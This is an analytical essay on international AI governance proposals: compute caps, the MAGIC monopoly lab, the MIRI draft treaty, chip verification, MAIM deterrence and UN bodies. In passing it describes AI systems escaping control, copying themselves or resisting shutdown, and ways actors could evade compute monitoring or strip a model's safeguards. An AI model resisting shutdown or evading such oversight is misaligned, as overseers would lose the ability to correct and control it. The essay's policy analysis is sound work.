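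The paper suggests a lower "Frontier Threshold" and a higher "Horizon Threshold", both based on the total computation used in a training run. A developer that reaches the lower threshold must accept close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by its national authorities. A run that reaches the higher threshold is prohibited by default.

Miotti calls these the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and proposes letting a company train a model between them only after it gives a regulator affirmative evidence that the model is safe. The regulator would not have to show that the model is dangerous. MAGIC would certify the regulators, much as Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization would certify states. Development below the danger threshold would continue as before.

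Both papers suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for the prohibition. Some copies of the MAGIC paper misprint this without the superscript, as "1024".

The intended limit was still low for its time. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out seven months before the MAGIC paper. Dividing that by 10^24 gives 20, so the leading model of the day was already 20 times over the proposed limit. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Later proposals set their thresholds much higher:

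| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of MAGIC's limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's suggested limit | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Belfield's threshold for reporting a run | 10^26 | 100 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Forethought's limit for training outside its project | 10^27 | 1,000 |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have limited new training to what Miotti describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT. The cap alone would not have withdrawn GPT-4, because it applies to training and not to the use of finished models. MAGIC's researchers would have started with models at about GPT-4's level, far above anything a company could still train.

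Miotti defends the low figure as a margin for error. AI systems already matched or beat most people on some difficult exams, several prominent researchers expected AGI within a few years, and better methods kept making models more capable for the same amount of computation. A cap that is too high lets someone build AGI outside MAGIC, while one that is too low delays harmless work. (Miotti's text reverses these two, but the context makes the reasoning clear.) Since then, companies have trained models with hundreds of times more computation, and no extinction-level disaster has followed. The margin was evidently wide, though this gives little assurance about the next hundredfold increase. Some campaigners still prefer the low figure. A later draft agreement, described in the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also uses it as the limit on training.

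### Research inside the monopoly

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build systems that are about as capable as existing ones but provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues want to replace the usual way of building large models, in which developers train a system whose internal workings they do not understand and discover some of its abilities only after release. One alternative they mention is "cognitive emulation", which tries to make a system's limits predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. Another, the "open agency" model, separates an AI system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little empirical evidence for such designs, and they think none of them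 could compete with an ordinary model given more computing power.

That last admission is probably the best argument for a monopoly. If safe systems are weaker or slower, careful companies will lose customers to careless ones. The paper calls this disadvantage a "safety tax". A global moratorium would let a safer but weaker design survive because no stronger rival would be on sale. The argument fails if safe designs are impossible. MAGIC would then have a monopoly on a technology it could never responsibly develop further, and its rules would require it to stop, which would amount to a permanent ban.

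Safety research could also help others build more dangerous AI if its results leaked. For example, MAGIC's staff might find a way to get the abilities of a large, poorly understood model from a much smaller one, so that there is less to understand and control. Another developer could apply the same method to the largest models and make them far more capable. The proposal therefore calls for MAGIC to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

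#### Secrecy and slower progress

The facility would have biometric locks, patrols, computers with no internet connection, and teams that know only their own part of the work. Scientists would undergo background checks and continuing scrutiny of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and their contracts would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. The proposal suggests a neutral site in a country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

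They cite the Manhattan Project, which had some 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep a large project secret. The project hid its purpose from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Foreign intelligence services would also be the ones most determined to steal MAGIC's models.

Secrecy would also slow the research. Outsiders could not check MAGIC's results, and teams inside might unknowingly repeat one another's mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. In response, they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though they accept that this would make security harder. MAGIC would then resemble Bengio's network, except that Bengio's laboratories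 would have no monopoly.

Under the moratorium, slow research is less of a problem than it would be for a company in a race. But it makes the monopoly harder to sustain, because member states are waiting for the benefits and outsiders may be catching up.

#### Members and benefits

All countries could join MAGIC through a treaty, perhaps championed by the United States and China. The proposal would open the moratorium to as many states as possible but restrict the most sensitive research to a smaller group, chosen based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international representation. A country could therefore give up frontier AI development without gaining access to the laboratory where that work continued.

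In return, that country would have some influence over a technology that a few companies now control, and a share of the benefits. According to the paper, the first benefits would probably come from narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. MAGIC could share the resulting medical discoveries at little cost. Systems that automate a large part of the economy would come later, if researchers judged them safe, and members would then have to divide much larger gains. The paper offers no formula for dividing them, and negotiating one could be harder than negotiating the moratorium.

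### How MAGIC treats misuse

The monopoly is meant to guard against loss of control. Hausenloy and colleagues most want to prevent harm from misaligned, runaway or escaping AI systems, and they argue for abandoning current training methods because developers cannot predict what those methods will produce.

The MAGIC proposal treats misuse mainly as a reason for secrecy. According to the proposal, even a well-designed system could be dangerous if it were stolen, so MAGIC must guard its models and choose its staff carefully. The proposal says much less about misuse by member states. A government that influenced MAGIC could try to use the world's only advanced AI against its enemies without having to steal it.

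For models below the threshold, they acknowledge the risk of misuse but reply that such systems take supervised rather than autonomous actions and are "largely controllable through human oversight and evaluation". This addresses the risk of accidents but not of misuse, because the person supervising the model may be the one who wants to do harm. A fraudster who uses a model to write to hundreds of pensioners, for example, is overseeing it the whole time.

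The description of small models as supervised tools has also become outdated. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses about 3.3 billion of its parameters, or weights, for each token, a word or piece of a word. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

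6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This figure is only an estimate and excludes any later fine-tuning, but it puts the main training run below MAGIC's limit. The model can write code and call other programs in a series of steps without a person approving each one. By 2026, anyone with a good home computer could run a model of this kind unmonitored.

Image generators need even less computation. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips for an early version. Even at top speed, the chips would have performed less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, under a fifth of the 10^24 limit. The limit would therefore allow people to train systems that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the harms already occurring.

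A cap would still have some effect on small models. Developers often train them on the outputs of larger ones, so if governments had imposed a cap in 2023, small models would probably have improved more slowly. A cap might also delay the most serious kinds of misuse, such as expert help with biological weapons, to the extent that these need a frontier model. But a cap imposed in 2026 would not remove the models that people have already downloaded.

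*Taking control* offers more against misuse than the MAGIC paper does. Governments would build a "kill switch", with officials who watch for danger and direct lines to developers and cloud companies, so that they could quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model. Miotti wants regular drills. In one example, users have discovered how to make ChatGPT carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, and the government practises by having OpenAI take it offline for a few minutes. Miotti's examples of affirmative evidence include showing that breaking a model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. These measures could work well against misuse of a model that runs on a company's servers, but they are useless once people have their own copies.

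### A Narrow Path

In 2024 Miotti and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and to create a stable international system in the meantime. It has three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety. Countries pass laws to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. They forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment, require developers to show that a model's abilities have predictable bounds, and license the training of large models. National regulators can shut down a project, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.
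- Phase 1, Stability. New international institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or because a state or private group secretly breaks the rules.
- Phase 2, Flourishing. Scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and then develop powerful AI that stays under human control.

The plan divides the international work of Phase 1 among three bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would set common rules and oversee them, a Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would do joint research, and an International AI Tribunal would judge disputes. Under *Taking control*, by contrast, MAGIC would do the research, set the compute limits, certify regulators and maintain the emergency switch.

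| Job | MAGIC, as described in 2023 | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | MAGIC | National laws first, then the Commission |
| Inspecting developers | National regulators, some certified by MAGIC, while states verify one another | National regulators, with the Commission overseeing common rules |
| Safety research | MAGIC | GUARD |
| Settling disputes | No separate body | The Tribunal |

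This division is an improvement for much the same reason as Hassabis's separate monitor. If MAGIC's researchers wanted to train a larger model, MAGIC itself would have decided whether their evidence of safety was good enough. A separate commission can refuse, and a state that thinks the commission is favouring a rival can take the matter to the tribunal. However, the safeguard depends on the three bodies being independent, and it will do little if the same two or three governments control them all.

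*A Narrow Path* also puts the ban and the international system before the effort to build transformative AI, whereas the 2023 design pairs an immediate moratorium with a laboratory that starts work on advanced AI at once. The later plan's rules reach further because they forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. This would stop a developer from using an AI system to discover better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would not do.

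In a discussion of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought that rule would be too unpopular to pass or, if governments softened it, too weak to matter. The authors replied that it applied only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimization and do not write by hand, and so did not cover most software. Another reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include nearly all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT. That objection is persuasive. Developers now use such systems to write much of their code, so a regulator would have to separate forbidden AI research from ordinary programming inside the same company.

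The plan's main concern is still loss of control. Its second phase addresses hostile states and private groups, but mainly because they might build superintelligence in secret. The plan offers little protection against a criminal who needs only a small model from 2025.

Like *A Narrow Path*, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, separates these jobs. It sorts AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems need no international rules, and higher-risk ones need a licence based on common safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory may build very high-risk systems, and nobody may build those that pose an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures. This ban covers the laboratory too, so it could not simply give itself permission to continue. The laboratory would work alongside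 a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, and a mechanism for settling disputes.

### Who would control the monopoly?

If MAGIC succeeded, it would own the world's most powerful technology. A faction that took it over, or a host government that sent in soldiers, could gain an advantage no other country could match. As with Hogarth's Island, nobody outside would have comparable systems if something went wrong.

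Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a few companies already make these decisions in private, and that an organization open to every country would be more accountable. *Taking control* likewise presents MAGIC as a form of democratic oversight. But neither paper explains how members would vote, who would appoint the director or how a minority could stop a dangerous decision. Forethought's later project answers such questions in detail, but its author still worries about concentrated power.

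*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* keeps concentrated facilities but gives states more ways to restrain them. An international organization would gather most frontier computing in a small number of secure sites and could stop dangerous work by restricting access to its computers and models. States could also monitor the sites and halt activity through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene on their own. These powers protect against a takeover better than broad membership alone. However, a state might also intervene against a harmless project that threatened its position, and the other members might retaliate.

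A slowdown could also leave several developers in place. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which many companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Concentrated power is one of the dangers the plan is meant to avoid. Inspectors would have more developers to watch than under MAGIC, and the developers would still feel some pressure to get ahead of each other, but no organization would have to be trusted as the only developer.

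### Falling compute needs

Like Belfield, Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could undermine a compute threshold. They propose to lower it over time.

If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match GPT-4 within MAGIC's original limit after three years. To keep the rule equally strict, MAGIC would have to lower its limit to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years. It would then have to supervise universities and small companies as well as a few large technology firms.

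Developers can also get around a limit on training by using more computation after training. A model that works for hours can solve some problems it would fail in a single attempt, and a limit on training runs would not cover that computation. A company might also train several models below the limit and combine them. The chip directory would help inspectors find large concentrations of hardware, but they would need rules about how owners use their chips as well as how much they train.

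Lowering the threshold is therefore reasonable for the first few years but a poor long-term solution. It gives MAGIC more time for safety research, and the arrangement depends on that research succeeding before too many others can build the same systems.

### Getting governments to agree

The MAGIC paper explicitly leaves political feasibility aside and presents its design as one possible scenario. It does suggest a route in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development would first impose national moratoria, which could become the basis for a treaty.

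Under Miotti's timetable for this route, one major country would cap training compute and build an emergency switch, then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after the first. Most major AI powers would sign within a year, by November 2024. Miotti and Wasil wrote a draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). No major power adopted the cap, and companies kept building larger models.

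*Taking control* cites polls as evidence of public support, including one in which 78 percent of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. But a watchdog could take many forms, and respondents who wanted one did not necessarily support closing their country's leading AI laboratories in favour of an international monopoly.

Hausenloy and colleagues find the Montreal Protocol the most encouraging precedent. Under it, countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, so consumers could keep their refrigerators. Under MAGIC, governments would have to give up frontier AI, which many of them regard as a source of military strength, before anyone has a safe substitute.

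Here, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, export controls do little against a country that can make its own chips. China would have less incentive to stay in the moratorium as its chip industry improved. The United States already designs the leading chips and would be giving up the largest lead.

Another problem is that *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decisions. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials may protect a successful AI company that brings jobs and prestige to their region. The IAEA already inspects some civil nuclear facilities in China without requiring the country's regulators to be politically independent. An AI treaty could likewise rely more on outside verification, but Beijing and Washington would first have to agree to admit the inspectors.

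Miotti has continued to campaign for international limits and in June 2026 called for an outright ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

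## Treaties that forbid superintelligence

MAGIC would have let one joint laboratory continue while every other developer stopped. A treaty without that exception has no such laboratory to guard, but its inspectors must still monitor all other developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, is probably the most detailed draft of such a treaty. Under its fifteen articles, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

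People who propose these treaties are mainly concerned about loss of control. They think humanity could probably survive large cyberattacks, new biological weapons or AI-assisted oppression, but not an AI system that permanently took power from people. They expect some governments to support a halt solely because it would also delay more powerful tools for criminals and armies.

### The prohibition

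Under Article I, the parties may not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) and must stop anyone in their territory from doing so. They must also prevent activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how much more progress is needed to reach it.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It treats a company that breaks the limit to make a better translation program the same as an army that wants a weapon. Inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended, so the difference between misuse and loss of control doesn't affect enforcement.

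### The numerical limits

The draft sets four main limits, which the drafters call best guesses:

| What the draft limits | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of models that existed before the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training runs that need no permission | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring required |
| Privately held groups of AI chips | Equivalent of 16 H100s | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

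The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many AI developers use, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each can perform roughly 10^15 useful operations per second in training. A forbidden training run on the largest unmonitored group would therefore take about two years:

16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

The same chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross even the lowest limit by accident. But on the same assumptions, a large data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about 28 hours, and an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it.

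By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

### The verification body

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules. Other countries could join the treaty, but the Council could amend it without their consent.

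Verification would begin with the chips:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every group of chips above the limit and moves it into a declared facility. Private owners may keep their chips and use them remotely.
2. The Technical Body tracks new chips from the factory to the data centre and must approve any transfer.
3. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP submits its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing.
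4. The Technical Body monitors the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
5. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, its operator must switch the chips off.

The Council can also order a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But this requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, gives no state such a veto.

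This is a serious gap, because these are the two countries most able to break the agreement. The agreement would partly compensate by giving both countries all the information the Technical Body collects and letting each gather its own intelligence. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer who knew of a hidden data centre could report it even if Beijing refused an inspection, though at great personal risk.

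### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check compliance with an agreement when a well-resourced government might be cheating.

The easiest thing to verify is where the chips are. Inspectors could count them and install cameras immediately. Timed signals between chips and servers around the world might eventually reveal each chip's location. For this to work, each chip would need a secret key that its owner could not extract, because an owner with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

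Confirming that known chips are not training a large model is harder. In one method, the data centre records what each chip has done and inspectors verify the records. Any chip time left unexplained must be too short for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of that capacity to rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP.

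Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Answering users' questions requires little communication between groups, while training a large model across them requires a lot. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. A government might still try to spread a secret training run over many smaller data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

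The last task is to verify tests of a model. Secure hardware could confirm that the tested model is the one its developer uses, but the tests may not reveal whether the model is safe. A ban on large training runs largely avoids this problem because inspectors measure computation and don't have to judge the finished system.

Most of the methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart believe that physical access can often substitute for them, so an early treaty would depend on governments letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

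The draft agreement also relies on the assumption that existing models cannot advance the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves, which the drafters thought was probably true in August 2025. AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies, which makes the assumption less safe. If existing models could make important discoveries, inspectors would have to check what people used them for, which the drafters warn could become impossible.

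### Research becomes something to police

Better training methods would weaken the limits on computation, as they would weaken MAGIC's. At the historical rate of improvement cited in the proposal, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s today would take nine days on the same chips after four years of progress.

Article VIII would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more advanced AI chips. The Technical Body would classify such work as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, and parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

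Inspectors would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Monitoring them would be more manageable than watching everyone who can train a model. But a small group pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

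The draft cites American nuclear law as a precedent, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. It also cites an international centre founded in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work. An AI treaty would probably need similar payments, since it would put many highly skilled people out of their current jobs.

#### Nobody is assigned the safety research

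The halt is meant to give researchers time to work out how to control superintelligence. The drafters would lift it only under conditions such as several years of successful safety research, broad agreement on methods, and strong protection against misuse. Yet the treaty does not assign that research to any institution. The Technical Body would develop better ways to monitor chips, while safety researchers would depend on whatever funding governments and private donors chose to provide.

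Researchers would also need permission for some of their work, because officials might prohibit a safety method that also made AI more capable. Strict rules about which methods to prohibit would protect the ban but could make it last longer. The MAGIC proposal at least included a laboratory where researchers could pursue such work in secret.

#### Standards become legal limits

Most of the bodies proposed since 2023 would set standards for developing or releasing AI safely. The most important standards in the MIRI draft instead limit how much training anyone may do. The Technical Body also keeps a list of approved techniques, and developers may not use a new technique in a monitored run until it is on the list.

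These limits can change much faster than ordinary international standards. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could tighten them at once for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. This speed would help if somebody discovered a far cheaper way to train models, but it would also let one official make a laboratory's current work illegal immediately.

### Beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty

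The draft agreement borrows the NPT's basic bargain, in which countries accept supervision in return for peaceful use of a dangerous technology. Members could keep and buy chips, while non-members could not. The draft also copies the NPT's review conferences but schedules them every three years instead of five.

The most obvious difference from the NPT is that no country may keep the forbidden technology. The NPT recognizes five nuclear powers, but here the United States and China would have to stop frontier training along with everyone else. They would still be privileged, because they would control the Council that interprets the rules.

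The draft is also meant to stop countries that never join from building superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence. A treaty cannot legally bind a state that hasn't agreed to it, so they rely on force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

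The NPT deals with governments that set out to build nuclear weapons, but a company could create superintelligence unintentionally by training a larger model than before. The drafters found a partial precedent in an international ban on lasers designed to blind people. That ban covers a weapon that states had not yet used widely, but it doesn't cover accidental development. The AI draft therefore forbids the steps that might lead to superintelligence, whatever the developer expects to happen.

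The agreement would therefore apply the same limits and inspections to deliberate and accidental creation of superintelligence, rather than separating binding safeguards from mostly voluntary safety standards as the IAEA does.

#### Force against violators

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a country or group if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The party could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

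The drafters justify this use of force as self-defence under the UN Charter. That is a bold interpretation, since many lawyers accept force only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, and an unfinished training run is not such an attack. The country under attack might also retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but its consensus rule would probably let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

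### Deterrence without an agency

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on similar threats but proposes no comparable agency. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence between states, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, and efforts to strengthen America's position.

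They call the deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains their argument that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. The threatened power would therefore attack the rival's data centres with malicious software or, if necessary, destroy their power supply with missiles. Neither side would start building superintelligence, because each would expect the other to attack.

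Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work by actor more clearly than the MIRI draft does. Their strategy tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, who may not care about retaliation, and to deter governments, which have data centres and power plants to lose. Deterrence could address loss of control as well as misuse by states, because a rival has reason to stop a dangerous project whether or not its owner would control the result.

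Without inspectors, however, governments have to guess how close their rivals are to superintelligence. They might attack a harmless project or miss one that an agency would have found. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects against sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which could create a "dangerously unstable situation". The MIRI draft carries some of the same risk, but its inspections would give governments better evidence before they acted.

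The strategy's third part, competitiveness, may also make its first part, deterrence, harder. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same approach, calls for more American chip design and manufacturing. China could reasonably see a growing supply of chips as preparation for the project that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

#### Miotti's coalition

Miotti's current proposal falls between a treaty organization and pure deterrence. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) calls on countries to prohibit superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements and deter everyone else. He writes that this "does not mean a global regulator." The proposal differs considerably from his 2023 proposal for an international monopoly and from his 2024 plan, which included three international bodies.

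He suggests that the West could verify the agreements through its leverage over chips. The West could use that leverage to punish a country that breaks its promise, but someone would still have to discover the violation. In practice, national regulators and intelligence agencies would carry out inspections, and national laws would set the standards. The article doesn't assign safety research to anyone.

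In another 2026 article, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti writes that AI systems are now threats, "not just humans". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligent system could copy itself and resist being shut down, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. If he is right, deterring governments is not enough, because threatening a system's owner does not restrain the system once the owner has lost control of it.

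Supporters also disagree about how long a ban should last. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports on an October 2025 open letter that would allow superintelligence to be developed once scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The MIRI draft follows a similar principle. The American senator Bernie Sanders instead wants a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

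### Misuse of AI that remains legal

Like MAGIC's cap, the MIRI draft would leave existing models in use. Fraudsters could keep using them, and the draft would mainly prevent them from getting much better models later.

The training limits would do little to stop someone from removing an existing model's safeguards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes:

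6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the amount that requires permission, and 10 million tokens is probably far more than the task needs.

The draft also leaves a gap for specialized systems. It encourages research on drug discovery, but a model that predicts how molecules affect the body might also help someone design a poison. The Technical Body could test models from monitored training runs for dangerous abilities, but it would not learn about models from smaller runs.

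Governments would also keep considerable freedom. The treaty does not forbid using permitted AI for surveillance or cyberattacks, and military data centres could receive less intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China work together on standards for open models that could help with biological weapons. They also imagine a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both are preliminary steps toward the agreement and do not appear in its articles.

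Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that governments should handle fraud, hacking and theft by applying existing law to AI. That is a reasonable answer to misuse of today's models, and most of it would be compatible with the treaty. It is a much weaker answer to loss of control, because courts can punish a hacker and deter others, but a company may already have strong reasons to keep its system under control and still fail.

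### Would countries obey?

Raus also doubts that China would comply, and thinks a ban would leave American companies behind while firms such as DeepSeek continued. The drafters agree that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years unless they also enforced it in other countries.

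They reply that superintelligence built anywhere would also endanger China. Philip Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, adds in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that a country seeking a military advantage could lose control of its own weapons. This shared interest is a good reason to negotiate, but it may not last if one government believes that it can control the technology and its rival cannot. The drafters acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They propose starting with declarations and exchanges of information, then testing inspections before the full ban.

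Even a sincere agreement could collapse quickly, because the treaty leaves chips in place. A country that decided to break it could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to respond, perhaps a decade, but would also end many legal uses of AI. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips and mention other protections, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. The switches would make cheating harder, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

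Raus also objects that there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The MIRI draft would not need one, because inspectors would enforce limits on chips and computation. But its ban would reach far beyond superintelligence and stop most improvement of general-purpose models. Miotti says his ban would let other AI development continue, including for defence. That makes it more attractive to governments, but they would have to decide which powerful systems count as superintelligence.

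Another objection is that the treaty could help authoritarian governments by giving them new reasons to monitor researchers and control computers. The drafters respond that superintelligence could give even more power to the few people who controlled it. They propose narrow powers and international oversight as safeguards. Their comparison supports a ban in general, but it does little to address the risk that a government would use the treaty as an excuse to watch or punish critics, including researchers.

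### What would people lose?

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that a ban could prevent AI from solving problems that threaten humanity. For example, AI that can design a deadly virus might also help scientists develop a vaccine against all such viruses. The article also argues that unlimited self-improvement by AI systems is doubtful, because most processes eventually stop improving.

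Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits. To reduce the loss, they would keep existing models available and allow specialized medical and scientific systems, some of which could exceed the training limit with permission. These exceptions would protect a program built to design vaccines, but not discoveries that depend on a more capable general-purpose model. Nobody knows how many such discoveries there would be.

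The drafters also think better defences would come too late against some threats. An AI system might find weaknesses in hospital computers before engineers could repair them all, and biological attacks may always be cheaper than protection against them. This argument is strongest when the halt is global, because if only law-abiding developers stopped, attackers could keep improving while defenders did not.

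The disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and at that level of risk, delaying a universal vaccine is justified. Someone who shares the Persuasion article's doubts will put the risk far lower and give more weight to the delay. Even if self-improvement eventually stops, as the article predicts, it could still produce a system that people cannot control.

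## What governments and the United Nations have proposed and built

Governments have taken far more cautious steps than proposals to ban superintelligence call for. By late November 2026, they had set up a scientific panel and a forum at the United Nations, and the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. A group of twenty countries had asked the UN to consider something stronger, but no international body had gained the right to inspect an AI developer.

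### Seven recommendations from 2024

The UN's present arrangements follow the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published in September of that year. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI the previous October, with 39 members from 33 countries serving in a personal capacity. They looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. They recommended seven new arrangements:

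1. A scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and would issue extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year. Governments could use it to tell one another, voluntarily, about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, and point out where new ones were needed.
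4. A network of training centres would teach officials about AI and give researchers access to computing.
5. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford computing, data and models.
6. A data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use in training.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the rest.

Most of this list is about sharing benefits, and none of it provides for inspections. The scientific panel would address both threats equally, since it would assess whatever risks its members considered important. The standards exchange would compare and debate standards that other organizations write. Safety research would get only a share of the global fund, which could pay for "governance, safety and interoperability solutions".

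### The agency that the advisory body held back

The advisory body also had to consider whether to recommend a new international agency for AI, and decided against it for the time being. During its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organization.

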